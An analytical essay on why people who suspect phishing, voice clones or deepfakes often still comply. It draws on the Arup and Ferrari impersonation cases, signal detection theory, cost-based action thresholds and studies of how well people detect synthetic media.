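# Why suspicion of AI-generated content often fails to change what people do

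## Noticing, suspecting and acting are different things

Social engineering is deceiving or pressuring people into acting against their own or their organisation's interests. Phishing does this by written message, usually email, and vishing does it by voice call. Fraudsters now also use deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Some people notice that a message or a voice is odd, wonder whether it is genuine, and still comply. Most training against phishing teaches people to look for signs of a fake and assumes that anyone who sees them will stop. In two cases from 2024, such doubts led to very different outcomes.

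### Two calls from the boss

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing because the message concerned a secret transaction, according to the police account in Magramo's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. He joined a video conference anyway. The people on the call looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues he knew, and he put his doubts aside.

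Everyone else on the call was fake, and the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, describes the conference as a recording that the fraudsters had generated from public video clips and voices, with no real exchange. The employee introduced himself briefly but otherwise had no chance to speak. The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* reported that he was reluctant to interrupt because the fraudsters had posed as busy senior executives. After the meeting, the fraudsters kept in touch with him by instant message, email and one-to-one video call, according to Global News' *Company out $35M after scammers stage video call with deepfake CFO, coworkers*. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (roughly US$25.6 million). The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed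 as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* gives the same chronology. The fraud came to light when he contacted head office in Britain.

Later accounts have tended to shorten that week. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) classifies the case as a same-day decision in which the fraudsters left the victim almost no time to check. The victim may well have decided on the day of the call, but he kept paying for days afterwards and could have phoned Britain on any of them.

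The Ferrari attempt came six months later. Lepido (2024) reported in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* that an executive at the Italian carmaker began receiving WhatsApp messages in July that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Both the number and the profile picture were different from Vigna's usual ones. The messages mentioned a big acquisition, a non-disclosure agreement to sign and the need for "utmost discretion". The executive then got a phone call from someone with Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different number because he needed to discuss a confidential deal, which might hit China-related snags and required a currency hedge. The executive grew suspicious, and more so when he noticed slightly mechanical intonations. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title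 of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, at which point the call ended abruptly.

Neither account is first-hand. The press learned what the Arup employee had thought from the police, after the money had gone. The Ferrari story relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode and on messages that Bloomberg saw; Ferrari declined to comment. If the reports are right, both cases began in much the same way, with a senior name, a secret deal and a recipient who sensed something wrong. The Ferrari executive then set a test that the caller could fail. At Arup, the fraudsters supplied the test themselves, a video call, and passed it. By the police account, then, the employee was no longer suspicious when he paid. Saying only that he "had doubts" doesn't distinguish this from paying while still in doubt, which is a different failure.

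### From oddity to action

Noticing means registering that something about a message, voice, video or output is unusual, without drawing a conclusion. Suspicion means seriously considering that the content may be fake or the request dishonest. Compliance means doing what the content asks, such as clicking, paying, disclosing or approving. Flagging means telling someone else about a suspicion or formally stopping the action it concerns. Verification means checking a request through a channel the sender does not control, such as calling back on a known number. One student in *International Students and Scams* (2025) received a text from a supposed academic adviser, thought it "highly irregular", and messaged the real adviser to check. The Ferrari question is a borderline case of verification because it was asked on the caller's own line. It worked because the answer came from a conversation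 the caller knew nothing about.

People can notice the same feature of an email and interpret it differently. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined spear phishing emails (phishing aimed at a particular recipient) written by language models. Among participants' remarks that treated urgency and pressure as a point for or against an email, 52.4% were favourable and 47.6% were unfavourable. One reader thought a 48-hour deadline added realism, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent?"

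*How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020), by the cybersecurity researcher Rick Wash, gives the most useful account of how noticing turns into suspicion. Wash interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts first took each email at face value and noticed small discrepancies as they tried to work out what the sender wanted. These discrepancies made them feel that they needed another explanation for the email. Usually, a link requesting an action then reminded them that phishing was a possibility. They became suspicious, looked for technical details that would show whether the email was phishing, and then deleted or reported it.

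People without security training go through most of the same steps. In an article for general readers, Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), Wash reports that almost everyone interviewed had noticed several problems with a fake email and had felt uncomfortable about it. They found it harder to remember that phishing exists and might explain those problems. Genuine emails often seem odd too, because the boss is having a bad day or the bank has changed a policy. Those who made the connection to phishing tended to know stories of particular incidents, at their own workplace or in the news.

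*Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* (Wash, Nthala and Rader, 2021) surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise, asking each to describe one suspicious email. It divided their handling of the email into noticing, expecting, suspecting, investigating, deciding and acting. Some 73% took at least one step to investigate, most often looking more closely at the sender's address. Far fewer went outside the email to check with the supposed sender: 9% visited the sender's website, 6% tried to telephone and 1% asked in person. While 78% deleted the email, only 32% pressed a button to report it as spam or phishing. These results describe people whose suspicion mostly worked, because the survey included only those who could recall a suspicious email, about half of those otherwise eligible. It also could not establish the order in which things had happened.

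"Alice", a university employee, was suspicious of an email but still clicked the link in it. In *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash sent a fake phishing email to 31 non-IT staff and interviewed them a few days later. They define suspicion strictly, as holding two explanations at once, that the email is what it appears to be and that it is not. Alice noticed that the email, supposedly from the IT department, came from an address she had never seen. She found an innocent explanation, since her own department had once asked for a special address. The link made her doubtful again, because a colleague had once infected several office computers by clicking on one. Her department's name in the text and the IT contact details at the bottom then reassured her. She considered forwarding the email to someone she knew in IT, or deleting it. But she had recently had a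 row with her boss about not acting on an email, so she clicked the link and filled in the survey.

Alice is a better example than the Arup employee of suspicion failing to change what someone does, because her doubt was correct and she could check it. A person can be good at telling fake emails from genuine ones and still need a lot of evidence before treating one as fake. Psychologists call the ability "sensitivity" and the amount of evidence needed the "criterion".

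### "Was this made by AI?" and "Is this request dishonest?"

AI-generated and human-made content can each be honest or dishonest, but it is easy to take evidence of AI origin for evidence of dishonesty, and a human-sounding voice for a sign of good faith. A clinic may honestly use a synthetic voice to remind patients of their appointments, whereas the Arup conference was AI-generated and dishonest. In 2017, before AI text generators were in common use, someone posing as a construction contractor emailed an employee of MacEwan University in Canada and asked to change the account number for payments. Almost $12 million was at stake, and the fraud emerged a week later when the real contractor called to ask where the money was, according to Route Fifty.

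The remaining combination, an honest request from a human sender, can look worse than any of these. One respondent in the survey by Wash and colleagues received an emailed fraud alert asking them to call a company they did business with, at a number that did not match the one on file. They called it anyway, refused to give any information, hung up, and then called the company on a familiar number. The email was genuine and "just poorly constructed".

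Signs of AI count against a request mainly when the sender claims to be a particular human. Mechanical intonation was strong evidence of fraud in the Ferrari call because the caller said he was Vigna, but it would not be suspicious in an appointment reminder. A request without such signs can still be fraudulent, as MacEwan's loss shows. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the Arup incident "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) and observed that people have always tried to deceive others for gain.

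The distinction affects what an experiment can measure. Researchers who play recordings and ask "is this voice real?" learn whether listeners notice a fake, which doesn't directly show whether they would have paid. The distinction also explains why verification is so useful. Asking about Vigna's book recommendation would have exposed a human mimic as quickly as a voice clone, so the executive did not have to decide which one he was talking to.

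### What would test the claim

To find out whether suspicion changes what people do, researchers need to compare how often people comply with the same deceptive request when they suspected it before acting and when they did not. If many of those who suspected it comply anyway, suspicion often fails to stop people, but it may still protect some of them if the others comply even more often. If both groups comply at about the same rate, suspicion has almost no effect.

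News reports and interviews with victims supply a different figure, the share of victims who had doubts. By Bayes' rule the two are related as follows:

P(suspected | complied) = P(complied | suspected) × P(suspected) / P(complied)

The share of victims who had doubts therefore depends on how common doubt was among all recipients. Suppose two firms each have 1,000 staff who receive the same fraudulent email. In both firms, 10% of the staff who suspect the email comply with it, compared with 30% of those who don't suspect it.

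| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who suspect the email | 200 | 800 |
| Doubters who comply | 20 | 80 |
| Staff who do not suspect it | 800 | 200 |
| Non-doubters who comply | 240 | 60 |
| Total victims | 260 | 140 |
| Share of victims who had doubts | 8% | 57% |

Doubt cuts compliance by two thirds at both firms. But most of the victims at Firm B had suspected something, so an investigator who spoke only to victims might conclude that suspicion is useless there, even though it prevented more losses at Firm B than at the other firm.

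Such a count leaves out people who suspected and refused. They lose nothing and mostly delete the message, so few of them appear in police files. In the Arup case, other employees could have served as comparisons. The fraudsters contacted a handful of them, according to Global News, but police did not release details of those exchanges. The Standard reports that colleagues were also deceived, but does not say whether any had doubts.

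People's memories are also unreliable. In the university study by Nthala and Wash, computer logs showed 16 people trying to log in to the fake page, but only 6 people remembered the page when interviewed. One man logged in, became suspicious at the next screen, and reviewed what he had just done in case it was dangerous, but did not recall logging in. Memories of doubt are probably no more reliable, since someone who has learned of a fraud can easily remember slight unease as suspicion. The order of events gets lost too. A participant in *International Students and Scams* who had a real unpaid road toll clicked a link about one and recognised the phishing site only afterwards, too late for doubt to affect the click.

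A fair test would have to record suspicion before the person acts, but asking people whether they are suspicious reminds them that fraud is possible, which is the step Wash found them missing. Even a clean comparison between doubters and others would not show whether doubt caused any difference in what they did. Doubters may be more careful people in general, or may have received less convincing fakes. Some experiments have recorded doubt and compliance in the same people, and the strength of their evidence depends largely on how they handled these problems.

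## How a correct doubt can still fall short of action

An employee may reasonably estimate a one-in-five chance that a payment request is fraudulent and still pay it, because that chance can seem too low to justify refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, helps explain this. It separately measures sensitivity, which here is how well the employee distinguishes fraudulent requests from genuine ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before treating a request as fraudulent. How sure someone should be before refusing depends on the consequences of paying a fraudulent request and of refusing a genuine one, and the answer can differ enormously between an employee and an employer.

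### Ability and readiness

In *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk*, Kaivanto (2014) applies the theory to phishing. Each reader in effect scores each email by how suspicious it seems and treats any email above their own cutoff as phishing. Phishing emails score higher on average than genuine ones, but the scores overlap, so no cutoff separates the two perfectly.

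A reader who calls a phishing email phishing scores a hit, and a reader who says the same of a genuine email raises a false alarm. If H is the hit rate, as a share of all phishing emails, and F is the false alarm rate, as a share of all genuine ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average score of phishing emails and the average score of genuine ones. When d′ is zero, the reader is guessing. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the reader needs more evidence before calling something fake.

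Suppose an employee recognises 80% of phishing emails but also mistakes 20% of genuine ones for phishing. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and her c is 0. A colleague with the same d′ is just as good at telling the two kinds of email apart, but he recognises only 50% of phishing emails. Since z(50%) is 0, his z(F) must be −1.68, which means he wrongly suspects about 5% of genuine emails, and his c is 0.84. He troubles far fewer honest senders than she does, but if both act on their judgements, half of the scams sent to him succeed, compared with a fifth of those sent to her.

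Making people more suspicious does not necessarily make them better at telling real content from fake. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection by people with differing hearing abilities, cites evidence that warnings about manipulated content may lead people to call more authentic clips fake without helping them spot deepfakes.

The formulas assume that the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width. *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior* (2018) tested this assumption on people's responses to phishing in a simulated inbox and found that the model fit the responses.

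### How much doubt is enough

Let p be the probability of fraud in the employee's mind, C the cost of refusing a genuine request, and L the loss from obeying a false one. Complying costs p × L on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × C. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

The action threshold is the probability of fraud above which refusing a request has a lower expected cost than complying. For an employee, refusing a genuine request might cost the equivalent of $100 in delay, embarrassment and an annoyed boss, while obeying a fraudulent one might cost $300 in blame and lost time. The threshold is 100/(100 + 300), or 25%. An employee who is 20% sure of fraud expects to lose $60 by complying and $80 by refusing, and so complies.

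The employer may stand to lose $25,000 from the same payment. Using that loss in the formula lowers the threshold to 100/25,100, or about 0.4%. A doubt just too weak for the employee to act on would be about fifty times as strong as the employer needs.

Kaivanto's version of the rule also counts the disruption that follows a correct detection. An employee who catches a real attack must report it and sit through an investigation, which Kaivanto expects to be more disruptive than clearing up a false alarm. If that disruption amounts to a $100 loss for the employee, catching the fraud saves them $200 instead of $300, and the threshold rises from 25% to 33%.

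### What a single clue is worth

Reaching even 20% takes strong evidence when fraud is rare. Imagine that one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent and that an employee notices a clue, such as an unfamiliar address, which is 20 times likelier to appear in a fraudulent request than in a genuine one. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by this ratio:

1:999 × 20 = 20:999, or about 2%

In 100,000 requests, for example, 100 would be fraudulent. If the clue appeared in 40% of those and in 2% of the genuine requests, it would appear in 40 fraudulent requests and about 2,000 genuine ones. An employee who sees the clue and concludes that the request is almost certainly genuine has reasoned correctly.

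A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 29%, enough to cross the employee's threshold, but only if the two clues were independent, which they often aren't. A manager typing hurriedly on a personal phone may send a genuine email with an unfamiliar address, clumsy grammar and an urgent tone. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), which tested people on simulated workplace emails, each additional phishing-like feature in a genuine email cut participants' odds of classifying it correctly by about 32%. Additional features made phishing emails easier to classify correctly.

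The same arithmetic applies to automatic detectors. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes judging a defence partly by its precision, the share of its interventions that concern real attacks, at a stated base rate. Suppose a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of genuine contacts through. If 1% of contacts are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, precision falls to 8.3%, and a recipient who ignores a warning will usually be right.

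The base rate and the costs together determine the best cutoff. On Kaivanto's rule, a person should refuse when the evidence is likelier under fraud than under honesty by a factor of at least

(share of requests that are genuine / share that are fraudulent) × (C/L)

For bell curves of equal width, that factor equals e raised to the power d′ × c, which gives the best criterion for any level of ability. The table shows the results for someone with a d′ of 1.68 when one request in 1,000 is fraudulent.

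| | On the employee's costs | On the employer's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing a genuine request | $100 | $100 |
| Loss from obeying a false one | $300 | $25,000 |
| Action threshold | 25% | 0.4% |
| How many times likelier under fraud the evidence must be | 333 | 4 |
| Best criterion, c | 3.45 | 0.82 |
| Frauds refused | 0.5% | 51% |
| Genuine requests refused | under 0.01% | 5% |

An employee who considers only personal costs should let more than 99% of frauds through. Even the employer's best policy lets about half of them through. Lowering the criterion to 0, where the employee would catch 80% of frauds, would mean refusing about 500 more genuine requests for each additional fraud stopped. At $100 each, those refusals would cost roughly $50,000 to save $25,000. The employer would gain more from making refusals cheaper, or from improving people's ability to tell frauds from genuine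 requests, than from making everyone more suspicious.

### Judging an email and deciding what to do with it

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) compares two tasks that most phishing experiments treat as one. In the detection task, participants said whether an email was phishing, and in the behaviour task, they said what they would do with it. According to *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019), a later paper on the same data, participants saw a cartoon about how to spot phishing and then checked the inbox of a fictional employee. The inbox held 19 phishing emails, 19 genuine ones and two attention checks. For each email, participants could click the link or open the attachment, reply, archive, delete, report it as spam, or do something else. They also rated their confidence and how bad the consequences would be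 if the email was phishing and they fell for it.

The first experiment, with 152 people recruited online, varied the order of the two tasks and whether participants knew how common phishing was in the set. In the second, different participants did each task. Performance differed between judging and acting, but not with the other variations.

In the first experiment, participants correctly identified 56% of the phishing emails and 77% of the genuine ones. Those averages imply that, when judging emails, participants had a modest ability to tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.9) and were somewhat reluctant to say "phishing" (c of about 0.3). They were more careful when choosing what to do, leaving roughly three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked, according to *Gone phishin'* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon University press release about the study.

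Participants labelled 44% of the phishing emails genuine and clicked on only about 25%, so every click could have come from someone who saw nothing wrong. This counts against the claim that people recognise a fake and then obey it. The figures also imply that, for at least 19% of the phishing emails, participants called the email genuine but did not click its link. Some of them may have had a doubt too weak to make them say "phishing" but strong enough to stop them clicking.

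Others may have had no interest in the email. Archiving a message avoids the trap whether or not the reader suspects anything, and someone who rarely clicks on links will avoid most phishing links too. Telling caution from indifference requires comparing the share of phishing links that people leave alone with the share of genuine links they leave alone. If the shares are similar, people are avoiding links in general and hardly distinguishing phishing links from genuine ones. Caution also carried little risk in this setting, because nobody was waiting for Kelly Harmon to reply. C in the threshold formula was therefore close to zero, whereas an employee who ignores a real manager may face consequences.

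Canfield et al. found that people who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, which fits the formula, where a larger L lowers the threshold. This is a correlation, and people who are already wary may also imagine worse outcomes. More confident people were more willing to treat emails as legitimate and tended to be better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones, but confidence was a poor guide to whether a particular answer was right. *Better Beware* reports that, across this sample and a later one, participants who were 90–99% confident about a phishing email had classified it correctly only 56% of the time. The share of participants who caught a given phishing email ranged from 15% to 85%, yet average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for every email. The most deceptive emails therefore aroused hardly any doubt, and no change in the action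 threshold would have helped the people they fooled.

A high catch rate does not prove skill either. Casey Canfield said in the press release that some participants caught the vast majority of phishing emails only because they were biased towards thinking everything was phishing. Suspicion also spoiled one attention check, an email with instructions to answer that it was not phishing. So many readers found this suspicious that the researchers dropped the check from their analysis.

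Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, tested whether performance on the task predicts trouble in real life. They gave it to members of the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running study whose volunteers let researchers monitor their home computers. The volunteers' ability was similar to the earlier sample's, and their scores correlated with a questionnaire about security intentions. But the scores were unrelated to the presence of malicious software, web addresses or files on their computers.

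That result is weak evidence, because phishing is only one way to pick up a malicious file, and 84 of the 93 people in the relevant analysis had at least one. With only nine clean computers for comparison, a real link would have been hard to detect. The 2019 reanalysis did find a weak link, in which people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files. But that finding depends on the same nine computers, so neither result is much help in judging whether laboratory scores predict who will fall for a scam.

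If people's ability is limited, shifting their criterion may help more than trying to improve their ability. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) used estimates of ability and caution from earlier research to simulate the costs and benefits of each approach. The most vulnerable users were both less able and less cautious, and they accounted for a large share of the total risk. Interventions that made users more cautious had a greater net benefit than those that improved their ability. The earlier example suggests why. The colleague who catches 50% of phishing emails could catch 80% just by moving his cutoff, though he would also raise more false alarms. To catch 80% without more false alarms, he would need a d′ of about 2.52, which is 50% higher than his current one.

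The simulation showed a general benefit even for the least vulnerable users, but the employer in the table would lose money by raising its catch rate from 50% to 80%. The results differ because the two cases make different assumptions about how common attacks are and how much each false alarm costs. The case for more caution is strongest for users whose cutoff starts far too high.

### When fakes are rare

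Half of the emails in Canfield's task were phishing, compared with less than 1% of real-world emails, according to *Better Beware*. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) used simulated clerical work to show that email attacks are more likely to succeed when they are rare. Participants handled 300 emails involving sensitive personal information, of which 1% (about three emails), 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, meaning that each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. They call this a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the worse people become at catching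 the rest. The filter can still be worth having. If it cuts attacks from 20% of emails to 1%, people would have to become more than 20 times as likely to miss each one before the total number of successful attacks rose.

Part of the effect comes from a shift in criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that when targets are rare, searchers score fewer hits, raise fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Some of that shift is sensible, since the best cutoff rises as targets become rarer. But eye-tracking studies in the same review found that searchers also look at fewer objects in each image. Rarity can therefore keep a searcher from looking at the threat at all, which leaves them with no doubt to act on.

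Checking whether a person matches an identity document is closer to spotting an impersonator. In *You shall not pass*, a series of experiments on fake IDs, participants made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches. This happened even when the rarer kind made up 20% of trials, far more than the likely share of passengers who present a fake ID.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of trials. It describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people search in pairs or slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also raised false alarms.

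### When it is reasonable to comply

If an employee's threshold is 25%, complying at 20% is not a lapse of attention or nerve. Kaivanto cites a broader version of this argument by the security researcher Cormac Herley, who says that users reject most security advice because it burdens them more than it benefits them. The argument is correct for the employee's own costs in the example. Complying saves the employee an average of $20, but it carries an expected loss of $5,000 for the employer.

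This explanation is much weaker where people risk their own money. Someone who could lose $5,000 in savings and would suffer $100 of inconvenience by refusing a genuine request has a threshold of about 2%, so a 20% doubt should stop them. The explanation also doesn't account for large payments from the employer's point of view. Even if refusing a genuine transfer had cost Arup $10,000 in delay, its threshold for a loss of $25.6 million would have been about 0.04%. The employee's first suspicion of phishing was surely stronger than that, although the video call had removed it by the time he paid.

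The calculation also leaves out a third choice, which is to check. Suppose the employee can settle the matter with a phone call that costs $5 of their time. At 20% doubt, complying costs an average of $60, refusing costs $80 and calling costs $5. Calling beats complying whenever p × L exceeds $5, which for a loss of $300 means any doubt above 1.7%. The single clue that raised the probability of fraud to only 2% would therefore justify a call, even if the employee ignored the employer's losses. For the employer, the threshold is 0.02%, which is below the base rate of 0.1%, so it should want a call before every such payment, even when nothing seems odd.

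If an employee doubts a request and could check it with a phone call, complying without checking is usually a mistake, even considering only what the employee stands to lose. It can still be reasonable if calling would offend a superior or if nobody can be reached in time.

People may also set their threshold too high even when they bear the whole loss themselves. Kaivanto recalculates the best cutoff using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually weigh risks. With the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, a loss 250 times as large feels only about 129 times as bad. That would nearly double the threshold, from 0.4% to 0.8%. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, doesn't change the threshold, because complying and refusing both risk losses and the extra weight cancels out. Kaivanto concludes that people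 will let through too many attacks even if their losses match the organisation's.

This assumes that people weigh their options. Embrey and Kaivanto (2018) argue in *Many Phish in the C* that no single decision rule can describe how people respond to phishing. In their model, the same person may deliberate over one email, click on another from routine and a third from impulse, depending on the circumstances and how the attacker frames the request. Targeted phishing often exploits the routine trust that employees place in emails from bosses and colleagues, and Embrey and Kaivanto think most organisations would stop functioning without that trust. An employee who clicks from routine is not weighing a doubt against any threshold, so making refusal easier or the possible loss larger would not by itself change what they do.

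## How well people notice AI-generated voices, video and text

An employee who mistakes a cloned voice for the real one has no suspicion to act on, however little it would take to make them act. Researchers usually measure how often this happens by mixing genuine and AI-generated recordings and asking people which is which. Most groups do somewhat better than guessing. The largest recent experiment also suggests that people now mistake more genuine recordings for AI-generated ones than they used to.

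### Voices

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments. Each player heard one English clip at a time, called it real or fake, and then saw the right answer. About half the clips were real, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. An earlier round, in 2021, tested 472 people on 13 systems. Between the rounds, accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

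Müller and Choong conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have become more sceptical of recordings in general. The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. If players could hear the flaws as well as before and were calling more recordings fake, they should have caught more fakes, and they did not. The published averages imply that between 2021 and 2026 players became less able to tell the two kinds of clip apart (d′ fell from about 1.21 to 0.92) and slightly readier to say "fake" (c moved from about 0 to −0.10). If c had stayed at zero, the 2026 players would have caught about 68% of the fakes instead of 71%.

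Newer speech systems probably explain part of the loss. Players caught 61.3% of clips from commercial services, compared with about 75% from older designs. But the public may have changed less than it appears. The players were volunteers, many of them young, and the real recordings came from different collections than in 2021. If the real recordings sounded worse this time, players would have rejected more of them without being any more suspicious.

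Someone who answers the phone is more likely to wonder whether the caller is who she says she is than whether the voice is real. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested both questions in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without mentioning AI. Listeners took the clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, but confused two real people who sounded alike a median of only 11% of the time. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were AI-generated, correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The speakers were presumably strangers to the listeners, and people may do better with a colleague's voice.

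In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips to 22 people. Half the clips were AI-generated and half were recorded by humans, using scripts that a fraudster might read, such as ones about a compromised bank account or a lottery win. Accuracy was 37.5%, and d′, a measure of how well listeners could tell the two kinds of clip apart, was close to zero. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but "unsure" answers counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average.

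With only 22 participants, the study shows little more than that these particular clips were hard. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16, so a few different recruits could have changed the average substantially. There were eight clips of each kind, so a single answer changed a listener's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. All the clips came from two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one stilted human speaker would have affected a quarter of the test.

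The listeners' explanations are more informative than their scores. They took pauses, breaths and "um"s as signs of a human, although the researchers had scripted the same hesitations for both human and AI voices. One listener decided a voice was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services", and a person who reasons this way can recognize a synthetic voice and still trust the caller.

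### Video, images and text

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% overall, with 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video, 53.2% for images and 52.0% for text. The preprint was titled *As good as chance* because the margin of error around each average includes 50%. But the margins are wide, running from 38% to 83% for audio, so the results are as compatible with a modest ability to detect deepfakes as with none.

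Headline figures can make people look worse at spotting deepfakes than they are. Which? (2026), a British consumer organisation, showed two deepfakes and two real videos to a representative sample of 514 adults and reported that 70% failed to classify all four correctly. Someone who judges each video correctly 74% of the time will get all four right only 30% of the time, so the result fits a fairly good success rate on each video.

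*You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) reported accuracy of about 80% on silent videos. Viewers accepted 27% of the deepfakes as authentic, and 32% of those showing widely recognisable public figures. The same viewers identified human look-alikes 95% of the time. Work by the psychologist Natalie Ebner and colleagues, covered by Science News in *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* (2026), suggests that people may be better than automatic detectors at spotting deepfake videos, though they are far worse with images.

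In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,438 judgments of news fragments from 504 people, who rated whether each fragment was written by a machine and whether it was fake news. Participants were right about authorship 58.4% of the time and about fake news 68.1% of the time. They recognised AI-written stories as machine-written 44.6% of the time when the stories were true and 58.6% of the time when they were false. They may have been judging who wrote a story partly by whether it seemed true. If so, an accurate, well-written AI message would arouse little suspicion.

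### When suspicion grows but ability does not

In the same experiment, people who were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more likely to think a machine had written what they read (a correlation of 0.20), but they were hardly any more accurate (correlations below 0.12). Both relationships are weak, but they illustrate a general problem. If people become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes, their suspicion becomes weaker evidence that something is fake.

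Suppose a woman with a d′ of 1 receives 1,000 calls, of which 10 are fake. After reading a lot about voice cloning, she lowers her criterion from 0.5 to −0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fake calls she doubts, out of 10 | 5 | 8.4 |
| Genuine calls she doubts, out of 990 | 157 | 495 |
| Chance that a call she doubts is fake | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Chance that a call she does not doubt is fake | 0.6% | 0.3% |

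She now doubts about eight of the fakes instead of five, which is an improvement if she acts on every doubt. But she also doubts half of her genuine calls. If she checks every call she doubts, she will find about one fake in every 60 checks, down from one in 32. She could reasonably conclude that her doubts are seldom worth checking and start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

The listener's suspicion is still useful, because it makes the calls she accepts safer. If she doubted every call, her doubt would not help her distinguish fake calls from real ones. In Müller and Choong's game, a verdict of "fake" was 2.7 times as likely for a fake clip as for a real one in 2021, but only twice as likely in 2026, so a doubt had become weaker evidence that a clip was fake. It is harder to say whether people respond by discounting their doubts, because the game recorded only their verdicts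 and gave them nothing to act on.

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, came close to measuring doubt that does not help people tell fake videos from genuine ones. They divided 1,093 people in Britain into three groups and showed each person five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine videos. The other two groups saw four genuine videos and a deepfake, and only one of these groups received a warning.

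The researchers asked the unwarned groups afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen only genuine videos, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake. Noticing something odd therefore did not indicate whether a viewer had seen a deepfake. People who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something odd, but seeing the deepfake did not significantly change how often they did so.

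The third group learned beforehand that at least one video was a deepfake and had to pick it out. Of these viewers, 21.6% chose only the deepfake. The Independent reported that about 10% of unwarned viewers had identified it, so the warning roughly doubled the rate, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the unwarned viewers had answered a vaguer question. Among warned viewers who chose a single video, 39.3% were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

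The warning also made people suspect genuine videos. About 45% of the group called more than one video fake, and 78.4% called at least one genuine video fake. On a video platform, that might mean ignoring a few real clips. A finance department that treated genuine instructions this way would have to spend much of its day checking them or find reasons to let them through.

### Why laboratory results are probably too optimistic

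Most experiments tell participants that they are looking for fakes, which prompts them to consider the possibility before they have noticed anything. The experiments also tend to include many fakes and let people take their time. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) measured how well people detect deepfakes in less helpful conditions. They assigned about 180 people to each version of a test using short, silent videos of faces. In the standard version, half the videos were fake and viewers had unlimited time to study them. Viewers identified 73.3% of the deepfakes and mistook 28.1% of the real videos for fakes.

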